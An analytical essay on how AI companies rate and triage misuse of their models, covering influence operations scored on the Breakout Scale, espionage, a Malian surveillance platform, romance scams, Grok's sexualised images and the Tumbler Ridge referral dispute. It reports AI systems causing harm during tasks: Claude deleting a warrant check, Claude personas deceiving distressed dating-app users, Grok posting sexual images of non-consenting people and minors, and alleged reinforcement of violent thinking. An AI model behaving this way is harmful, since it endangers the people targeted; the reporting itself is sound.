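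The main Fish Food user generated seven of those tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text. The figures broadly support this, though not perfectly, since the larger account had about 725 times as many followers and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. Six tweets are also a very small sample.

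If OpenAI is right, a reviewer who sees only the prompt and the answer has little chance of predicting how far a post will spread. A social network can at least look up the followers of the account that posted it.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two campaigns that probably came from China. In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, operators posed as ordinary Americans and claimed that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to make comic strips about a grid operator's power auctions, and accounts on X posted such material beside links to real news stories. The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign produced cartoons and comments against American trade policy. Accounts that appeared to belong to the same network falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

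OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs", which stayed on X and got little or no observable engagement, as Category One. It did not rate the data-centre campaign separately but found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" there either. Category Two may fit that campaign better because its operators posted on several platforms, but the practical conclusion is the same, since hardly anyone outside the operation seems to have responded.

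This restraint is the main benefit of the scale. OpenAI needs data centres and could easily have presented opposition to them as the work of foreign agents. Many Americans have their own reasons to worry about electricity prices, and OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns. A rating showing that the campaign failed to spread makes it harder for anyone to dismiss those people as dupes. OpenAI still thought the campaign significant because it showed which arguments the operators were testing, but that is a judgment about intentions, which the scale doesn't measure.

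Large production figures can be as misleading as vague alarm, because they can make an operation that drew little response sound like a global crisis. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, aimed at audiences on six continents. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response, and it rated the operation Category Two. Nimmo hoped investigators would publish such ratings, partly so that their own reports wouldn't give an operation its breakout.

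Low ratings depend on how well the investigators searched. When OpenAI looked for a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, it found YouTube videos with no more than four views. But according to the user whose account led OpenAI to the campaign, platforms had already removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts, so the surviving posts may have been unrepresentative. Investigators also can't see most private messages. "No evidence of breakout" fairly describes what they found, but it doesn't prove that no breakout occurred.

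The same user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, described a much larger effort called "cyber special operations". In one update, he reported that his unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The posts spread poorly, but the user said the operators also harassed individual critics of the Chinese government. They circulated a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive, and filed thousands of complaints to get another dissident's X account restricted. They once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

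OpenAI could not verify all of this, though it found that false reports of Jie's death had spread in 2023 and that the other dissident's account was restricted. The user also reported that some dissidents had reduced their activity or given up. OpenAI thought these claims "should not be taken lightly", and it did not assign the effort a category. That seems sensible, because Category Two might have described the 50,000 posts fairly well but would have been a poor description of what happened to the dissidents.

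### Operations that want relationships

Nimmo's categories fit operations meant to reach as many people as possible, but not all operations are. Linvill and Warren (2023) point out in *Paths to Influence* that troll farms differ in their goals and capabilities, which shape how they deal with their audiences.

Anthropic ran into this problem in April 2025, when it reported on the customer who had used Claude to run more than 100 political bots. The bots posed as real people and sought lasting relationships with other users, so the operation could succeed without any single post going viral. Anthropic said such cases required new frameworks centred on "relationship building and community integration", alongside the Breakout Scale. It expected this kind of operation to become more common as AI made sophisticated campaigns easier to run.

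AI would have this effect because it can keep up more convincing friendships under false names than a person can. It can remember what hundreds of people said last week and answer each in a suitable tone. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes a system from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that had targeted 117 members of the US Congress, according to an internal dossier. Its accounts broadcast propaganda, but they also monitored what people said and learned from it.

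Suppose that accounts of this kind privately persuaded ten members of Congress to oppose a bill. Until one of them said something in public, an investigator would see only a handful of conversations on one platform, which suggests Category One. After a speech or a vote, the operation's rating would rise to Category Five or Six. That rating would be right, but too late to help anyone decide what to investigate. The early ratings would be low because the operators deliberately kept their work private.

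A 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, proposes a replacement that covers such operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts that the Breakout Scale is comprehensive and appropriate for operations that need virality. It adds three things to measure:

- Individual interactions between people and AI, where a single conversation may be the whole operation.
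- Community integration, or how far a false persona has become part of a real group.
- Information inherent to models, which presumably means claims that a model has absorbed and may repeat to its users.

The third addition covers spread that can't be measured by counting posts. If propagandists got a false claim into a model's training data, the model could repeat it in thousands of private answers, and an investigator who searched social media would find nothing.

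The paper applies both frameworks to case studies in which the Breakout Scale has trouble analysing an operation's impact, and concludes that the new framework can measure that impact accurately. The criticism of the Breakout Scale is convincing, since an operation that doesn't seek wide exposure will score low on exposure whether or not it works. The new framework's accuracy is harder to establish, because researchers would have to compare its results with the true impact, which investigators can rarely measure. It might be safer to say that the new framework covers kinds of influence that the Breakout Scale leaves out.

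Community integration would also be harder to observe than breakouts. Two investigators can agree on whether a newspaper printed a story, but they may well disagree about whether members of a chat group trust a newcomer. The evidence is often in private messages, which outsiders can't check. An AI company that hosted the operators' work may have some of it, including their instructions and their notes on each target. The company could therefore rate integration better than most outside researchers, but the public would be able to verify less of the rating.

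### Four ratings from September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and gives a category to all but one, a group of Russian state-media staff who used Claude to write and edit news. Anthropic found that the operations reached their widest genuine audiences through state media. It gave its highest rating, Category Four, to a Russian-run operation that broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Four of the other cases are a good test of whether a higher category means more harm.

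The Kenyan case is the simplest. One person used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50, instructing it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The person also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found that the tweets stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform and failed to reach or influence real people. It rated the operation Category One, and that rating seems to miss little of the harm.

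The second case was an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. Its operators had an AI agent clone a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. They used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of individuals.

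Anthropic rated this Category Two because the group distributed content on several platforms through its own media and amplifier accounts. The rating was based on this public activity and not on the conversations, which were probably the most dangerous part of the operation. A man in Iran who thinks he is writing to a friend may reveal a name or a plan, or agree to help a group he would otherwise avoid. He could go to prison if the authorities found out. Anthropic doesn't report that this happened to anyone, but the risk doesn't depend on how many people see the group's posts.

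The third operation produced fake news in Bangladesh. One man, using 29 Claude accounts, ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" that generated headlines, stories and image prompts in fixed batches. He made at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. He aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy, using videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence of a wider audience, and still rated the operation Category Three.

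This rating looks one category too high by Nimmo's definition. Category Three requires several communities to be sharing the content on each platform, while content that appears on several platforms without breaking out belongs in Category Two. Anthropic used that reasoning to put the French agency's fake news sites in Category Two, along with the Malaysian election platform that had a setting for artificial views. The Bangladeshi videos seem to have spread no further. If the company's analysts can place similar evidence in different categories, the ratings are less reliable than Nimmo intended.

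The fourth operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), was aimed at a much smaller audience. Its operator used Claude to write complete testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, using the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. Neither speech was to mention the UAE. The operator also compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan's war, and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. In its list of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any of it reached its intended audience.

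Anthropic rated this operation Category Three because it was active on several social media platforms, and said that a higher rating would require evidence of broad public attention or policy impact. Under Nimmo's looser 2022 definition, a credible risk of a direct effect on diplomacy is enough for Category Six. The finished testimony, two chosen speakers and specific UN session come close to the detailed intent and apparent ability that he asks for. But someone who looked only at the fake accounts might choose Category Two. The scale fits this operation poorly, because careful people could place it anywhere from Two to Six.

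On the four ratings, the Bangladeshi and UN operations tie for first, followed by the activist's clone and then the Kenyan tweets. The tweets should also come last when judged by likely harm, but the activist's clone probably belongs above the Bangladeshi videos. As an illustration with invented numbers, if 40 contacts each ran a 1% risk of prison, the expected number of people jailed would be 0.4. For the videos to do comparable harm, 400,000 people might have to watch them and one in a million go on to seriously injure somebody. Such violence is conceivable, because the stories smeared student protest leaders and opposition parties in a country that had recently been through an uprising, but Anthropic found no sign of an audience that large.

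Anthropic has a good defence of its ratings. It introduces the scale under a heading about reach, and it bases the ratings mostly on public evidence that other investigators can check. Nobody outside the company could check a guess about the danger to an activist's contacts. A severity score might also tempt a company to exaggerate the importance of its discoveries. And Anthropic doesn't seem to have used the ratings to decide how to treat the operators, since it banned the accounts in all four cases.

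This defence is strong if the ratings only describe how far operations spread, but weaker if they are meant to show which operation matters most. Anthropic suggests the second use when it says it applies the scale "to accurately evaluate the impact" of each one. AI companies also often find an operation while its members are still building it. Nothing has spread at that stage, so a low category may only reflect early detection, and investigators can't use it to judge which unfinished operation would have done the most harm.

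### Other ways to judge impact

Nimmo's Breakout Scale still compares well with the alternatives. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) reviews six frameworks from disinformation researchers and finds that only two give clear, usable instructions for measuring impact and include some way of flagging the worst cases. One is the Breakout Scale, which it describes as weighted towards reach but designed with scepticism about raw metrics. The other is EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index, so the review is not neutral. The remaining frameworks mention harms such as polarisation and threats to public safety but leave users to work out how to measure them.

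The index relies much more heavily on counts. In the latest version, by Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025), an analyst scores a hoax on eight indicators, including views, shares and reactions, languages, and whether mainstream media repeated it. A hoax gets no points for up to 10,000 views and three points for more than a million. The analyst then scales each indicator to a maximum of 1 and averages them. A result above 0.75 counts as "alarming".

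One indicator covers calls to action, but it doesn't measure severity because its score equals the hoax's engagement score, which is normally zero until the hoax has more than 1,000 shares and reactions. Suppose someone sends 200 neighbours a plain text message that falsely accuses a man of child abuse, gives his address and urges them to go there. If the message stays on one platform and in one language, gets no press coverage and comes from an unknown sender, it scores zero on all eight indicators. The index may work well enough for fact-checkers choosing among public rumours, but it would be dangerous to use for a queue that also contained messages like this one.

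EU DisinfoLab distinguishes potential impact, which analysts infer from digital traces, from effective impact, which is a change in what people think or do. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin count only a change in behaviour as influence, and they want analysts to compare what people did with what they would have done otherwise. By that standard, Categories One to Five describe circulation rather than influence. Even in Category Six, a policy response counts as an effect only if the government would not have acted anyway.

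They also explain why a small audience may be enough. A little-known story can have an effect if it reaches people who are already close to acting, while a well-known one may have little effect. Messages also tend to work through people the audience trusts. The operators who copied the Iranian activist used the trust his contacts already had in him, and they needed no audience beyond those contacts.

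This definition of influence is hard to fault, but it is of limited use to someone who has an afternoon to choose between two new leads. Estimating what people would have done otherwise requires a comparison group, or at least good data from before the operation began. Nimmo conceded in 2022 that measuring actual impact would require later analysis of much larger data sets. Researchers could use such studies to check whether operations in higher categories change more behaviour, and therefore how far triage teams can rely on the scale.

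Langlois-Berthelot and Janin also suggest comparing the likely results of different responses, including silence. Investigators who publicise a Category Two operation may warn its targets, or may give it the newspaper coverage its operators failed to get. The right choice can differ between two operations in the same category. A public warning about the Kenyan tweets would mostly have advertised them, but the activist's contacts needed to know that they had not been talking to him.

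## Harm that needs no audience

The operators who cloned the Iranian activist's account still needed a few dozen people to read what Claude wrote, but many people who misuse AI models need no readers except themselves. A user might ask for a program, a translation or a file on a named person, then use it, alone or as part of something he is building, to harm somebody else. Unlike the reader of bad medical advice, who is the person at risk, the only viewer here is the perpetrator, so the view count leaves out the people harmed.

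This kind of harm comes about in three main ways. Someone may use the output against people who never see it, as a hacker does with a program. They may send it to one chosen person, as a fraudster does with a love letter, where most of the damage comes from the payment the victim makes after reading it. Or they may share it with a small group who know the victim, as a pupil might with a fake nude of a classmate.

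### Tools that the victims never see

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal personal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to Anthropic, the criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped break into the networks and analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes appeared on the victims' machines, so a view count might have included a few dozen employees, but it would have missed the people whose personal data was stolen.

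Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an espionage operation against more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers it consistent with Russian state espionage. The spies copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also targeted the private messages of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. If the drone software helps Russian forces defeat Ukrainian drones, soldiers may die because of a theft that hardly anyone saw. Nimmo called not being seen an indicator of failure, which is true of propaganda but not of espionage, where staying hidden is part of succeeding.

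In the Malian case, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and an officer can enter any phone number to get a dossier on its user. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes the dossiers. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services, so people on those networks are in real danger, although Anthropic does not link any particular arrest to the platform. Banning the consultant did not stop the surveillance, because the finished system runs on the service's own machines with a different AI model.

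Another operation, which Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, tried to recruit informants on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Its operator used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Claude then helped pick out people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The operator paid particular attention to people whose relatives still lived in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, where the authorities could threaten them. Informants might face reprisals in Syria, and refusing might put a parent at risk. Claude refused several of the most serious requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to inform or how many accounts it banned. A view count for this operation would have been low, because only the operator and a few people in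 Syria read his messages.

In all four cases, the typical output had about one viewer, while the number of people exposed to harm ranged from perhaps a handful to most of a country's phone users. The conversations contained better evidence of potential harm than the audience size did. A reviewer who opened the Malian consultant's account could have seen a national interception system, an intelligence service as the customer and a request to drop the warrant check, without knowing how many people would look at the code.

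### Messages written for one person

Fraudsters do sometimes need an audience, at least to begin with. OpenAI named one scam "Date Bait". It very probably came from Cambodia and used social media adverts for a fake dating agency to attract Indonesian men with a taste for golf and yachts. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men on to private chats, where staff used ChatGPT to write and translate romantic or manipulative messages. The men had to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an imaginary data error. (That is roughly $1,200. OpenAI gives $12,000, which looks like a misplaced zero.)

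The number of people who saw the adverts would be a poor guide to the losses, which depend on several further steps:

money lost = people contacted × share who reply × share of those who pay × average loss

Suppose one gang shows an advert to a million people and 50 of them pay $200 each, or $10,000 in total. Another gang writes privately to 300 people and 10 of them pay $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total. The second gang does five times as much financial damage while reaching far fewer people.

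The second gang resembles "False Witness", another scam that OpenAI reported in February 2026. Its operators posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's centre for internet crime, offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud, then asked for deposits and a 15% "service fee". FBI officials warned that the scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly. The scammers' own messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars. The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate private messages, and a single translated message about a legal fee would look ordinary to a reviewer.

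OpenAI thinks "Date Bait" was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it could not verify the scammers' own figures for either operation. The "Date Bait" staff used ChatGPT to produce daily reports on their targets, with a "kill" value for each man, the amount they hoped to take from him in the final payment. Such estimates may be optimistic, particularly if staff want to impress their bosses, but for triage they are a much better guide to the likely harm than the number of views on an advert.

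AI also allows a company to run private deception on a large scale. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps presented as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. The users had to pay to keep talking. Some told the personas about a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character.

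No single conversation showed how the studio made its money, and the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. To see the scale of the fraud, a reviewer would have to group thousands of conversations that each had one victim. The number of people deceived would then be a useful measure, although it wouldn't show how much each person paid or how badly the deception hurt them.

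### Images that classmates or colleagues see

The harm from a sexualised image of a real person depends heavily on who sees it. Suppose a boy makes a fake nude of a girl in his class and sends it to 25 other pupils, while another user makes one of a famous actress that 25,000 strangers see. A ranking by views would score the actress's image a thousand times higher. Both are abuses, but the girl has to face her viewers at school the next morning. At work, three viewers could be enough to do serious harm if one is a woman's manager and the other two are her clients.

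Some people who promote these images advertise that the victim can be someone the viewer knows. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes. Hardly anyone who doesn't know the neighbour would look for an image of her, so it may never get many views however much damage it does.

Complaints are unlikely to make up for this, since a woman can't report an image in a group chat that she doesn't belong to. Even politicians with staff have trouble keeping track. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for such material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.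 They criticise the European rules for relying on victims to find and report the images.

The total of 50 covers several kinds of exposure. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. For another 22 members, they found a page that showed the member's biography or portrait beside a link to a "nudifier" app, which generates fake nudes from ordinary photos. Such a page may have few visitors and no sexual image, but one visitor could use the app to make an image and send it to the member's colleagues.

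Shultz and colleagues say that most of this harm is on small, often offshore sites. Their search can't establish that, because it covered only sites already known for such material and left out private chats and the large platforms. It does show that a regulator or company that looked only at widely viewed posts would miss a lot of this harm.

### When volume and severity rose together

The images Grok produced in early 2026 are the best counterexample to the idea that counts mislead in cases of this kind. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. Users could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes, and Grok posted the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared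 a picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, used AI to help analyse a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's counts. The third group's report, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), had appeared earlier, on 5 January.

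| Estimate by | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 | sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | people in minimal attire | 53% | none given |

Different definitions are a more likely reason for the gap between 41% and 65% than sampling error. The margin of error on CCDH's figure is less than one percentage point, which is too small to explain the gap. The *Times* counted only women and meant its estimate to be conservative, while CCDH included men and children and counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the prompts or original photos or determined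 whether people consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show people who had asked for the edit, as Musk presumably did for his bikini picture.

The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or about 0.5%, and scaled this up to roughly 23,000 for the whole period. The usual 95% interval for such a sample runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, without allowing for mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. But even the 101 images in the sample would justify an urgent response.

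Volume was a good warning sign here because one product feature kept producing the same kind of abuse. The fourteenfold rise in output was a strong reason to look at the feature immediately, and X could stop much of the abuse with one decision, without ranking three million images. The audience was also part of the harm, since strangers could see each woman's picture and copy the request that had produced it. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

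A product team that judged new features by engagement alone could easily have taken the week of the surge for a success. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history. He did not mention the images, and other events may have contributed to the record.

X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January and later barred users from asking Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. These measures greatly reduced the number of public images but did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. A falling count on X would therefore have shown that public abuse had decreased, but not how much had moved to private use. Grok also kept making sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK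 media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which cited Reuters.

Governments reacted quickly, but regulators have taken much longer to reach decisions. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that several countries had banned Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a case on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), and the European Commission followed two weeks later. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and had still made no finding against X. In early December Vergnolle was waiting for the outcome of the Commission's case.

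Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because British law did not cover that kind of one-to-one generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. A new EU ban covers the tools themselves, regardless of how many people would see the images. Kitson's (2026) *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* explains that, since 2 December, providers may not put AI systems on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making such images.

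### A few biological cases

Unlike the Grok images, biological misuse has very few published cases but could cause enormous harm. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support the development of weapons. To its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent attack. It also checked 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

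The number of known cases is a poor guide to the risk from biological misuse, which would rank last by that measure. Anthropic chose to publish five cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how often such misuse happens. Experts may not even agree on which cases to count, because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. If fraud losses grow, a company can move more reviewers to fraud and prevent many of next month's losses. It can't wait for biology cases to rise in the same way, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people before there was a trend to look at.

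Severity alone is not enough to set priority either. If every question about a virus went to the front of the queue, reviewers would spend most of their time on students and vaccine researchers. They need signs that a case is more dangerous than the rest, such as the aim of the work, the institution behind it and attempts to hide either. In one of the five cases, Anthropic's software appeared to have blocked every request related to the research, so a ranking by harmful answers delivered would have given the case a score of zero. Anthropic investigated anyway because it was concerned about the subject and the institution, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

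### Counting victims instead of views

A good objection is that the company could count victims, accounts or stolen records instead of views. Counting victims fixes the worst fault of view counts, which is that they make the extortion of 17 organisations look the same as a student's programming exercise. It works particularly well for fraud, where the number of victims times the average loss is close to the financial harm. Counts also work for stolen payment cards, which are similar enough that stealing a million is usually worse than stealing a thousand.

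The table shows these counts for some of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, including three not yet discussed. In the first, two Iranian units built surveillance tools, and one belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. In the second, a Chinese police academy student got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean questioning, close monitoring or stopping them from filing petitions. In the third, the Chinese company Alibaba covertly collected Claude's answers to train its own models.

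| Case | Accounts | People, records or other units | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malian platform | 1 | about 25 million SIM cards | who will be detained |
| Iranian surveillance | 16 | 6,388 people a year, by the organisation's own claim | what happened to them |
| Chinese "control" list | 1 of a linked group of 3 | 10 people | the loss of liberty each one risks |
| Russian espionage | not given | more than 20 organisations, 300,000 identity records | the military value of the drone software |
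| Alibaba's copying | nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | 151 million exchanges | that the units are answers, not victims |

The number of accounts is the worst of these measures. It mostly reflects how operators organise their work and how hard they try to avoid bans. Alibaba's copying ranks first by this measure, and the Malian platform ties for last. One account may also conceal many users. In one of the biological cases, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

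Counts of victims and records are better, but they give every item equal weight. The Russian spies' 300,000 identity records would far outweigh the messages of two former officials, although the messages may contain something that gets a source killed. The stolen drone software might count as a single file. Counts can also include people who are in a database but haven't been harmed. The Malian platform covers about 25 million SIM cards, but most of their owners will probably never hear from the intelligence service. Each of the ten people on the Chinese list, by contrast, had already been singled out by name.

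An AI company may also be unable to count the victims of a tool that its user sells. In another case from 2025, Anthropic found a criminal who had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic could identify the seller and ban the account, but the number of victims depended on what each buyer did with the ransomware.

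Every one of these counts is of limited use in triage because investigators usually learn the number of victims only after studying a case, and a reviewer has to decide which case to open. The Malian consultant's platform had intercepted no calls and produced no dossiers when a ban could still have prevented its completion. A reviewer could have estimated from the plans how many people were at risk, but only after opening the conversation.

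## Warning signs of violence and self-harm in private conversations

Reviewers can read a conversation that contains warning signs and still not do enough about it. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. Staff reviewed and banned the account, but OpenAI did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at a local school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to a column by the lawyer 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*.

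### What OpenAI accepts and what the plaintiffs allege

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the usage policy and whether it warranted a referral to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referral. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the threshold at the time as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The decision was apparently not automatic, because CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed that staff considered a referral.

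In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Newton's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*. 정 points out that an apology is not an admission of legal liability. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in California that month, and survivors of the attack, including pupils and teachers, filed 30 more in September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September, the province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco, seeking its recovery costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew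 of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

Both sides agree that OpenAI detected the account, banned it and did not call the police. They disagree about most of the rest.

| Question | OpenAI's position | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Why did nobody tell the police? | The case fell short of the threshold | The safety team urged a report, and management chose only to deactivate the account |
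| Who decided? | OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved | Officials responsible for public relations, including the global affairs chief Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team |
| What happened after the ban? | OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public | OpenAI failed to act when she opened a second account and carried on |
| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that could meaningfully enable violence | GPT-4o's design led it to accept and reinforce her violent thinking |

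OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports the allegations about the safety team and the second account, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the one about Lehane. British Columbia also argues that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Nobody has yet proved that, or shown in court how specific the conversations were or who made the decision, and the decision is hard to judge without knowing these things.

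OpenAI says it did not report the account to the police because the case fell short of its threshold, which concerns danger to other people and does not mention an audience. The case is therefore not an example of ranking by views going wrong, though such a ranking would have put the account near the bottom of any queue. It does show that a single account with no audience can matter more than anything else a company sees that year. It also shows that a company can detect an account without giving it priority. OpenAI's software caught the account and its staff discussed it, but the company responded with a ban that the owner got around.

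The requirement that a threat be "imminent" may have been a large part of the problem. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was about to happen in June 2025. A strict imminence test excludes people who plan slowly, even though those are the cases where police have the most time to intervene.

Waiting for clear signs that harm is imminent can also leave no time to act. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Harrison Dupré describes the suspect's chat logs in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. The suspect had asked whether a shooting there would make the news, and in his last prompt before the killings, he asked for help with the safety catch on his gun. A human reviewer could hardly have acted on that last message in time, but might have acted on the earlier one.

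### What 200 referrals can show

By April 2026, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. This is plausible but hard to test, because anyone who reads those conversations now knows what happened afterwards.

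O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months" before her letter, so that work probably began before the shooting. If the looser test was already in use by the time of the shooting, OpenAI could have found the account by applying it to old bans. This suggests that a company that changes its triage criteria should recheck the cases it closed under the old ones. Solomon made a similar request in March, when he asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

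OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day, or about one for every five million users. The company says they are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". But Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest or a charge.

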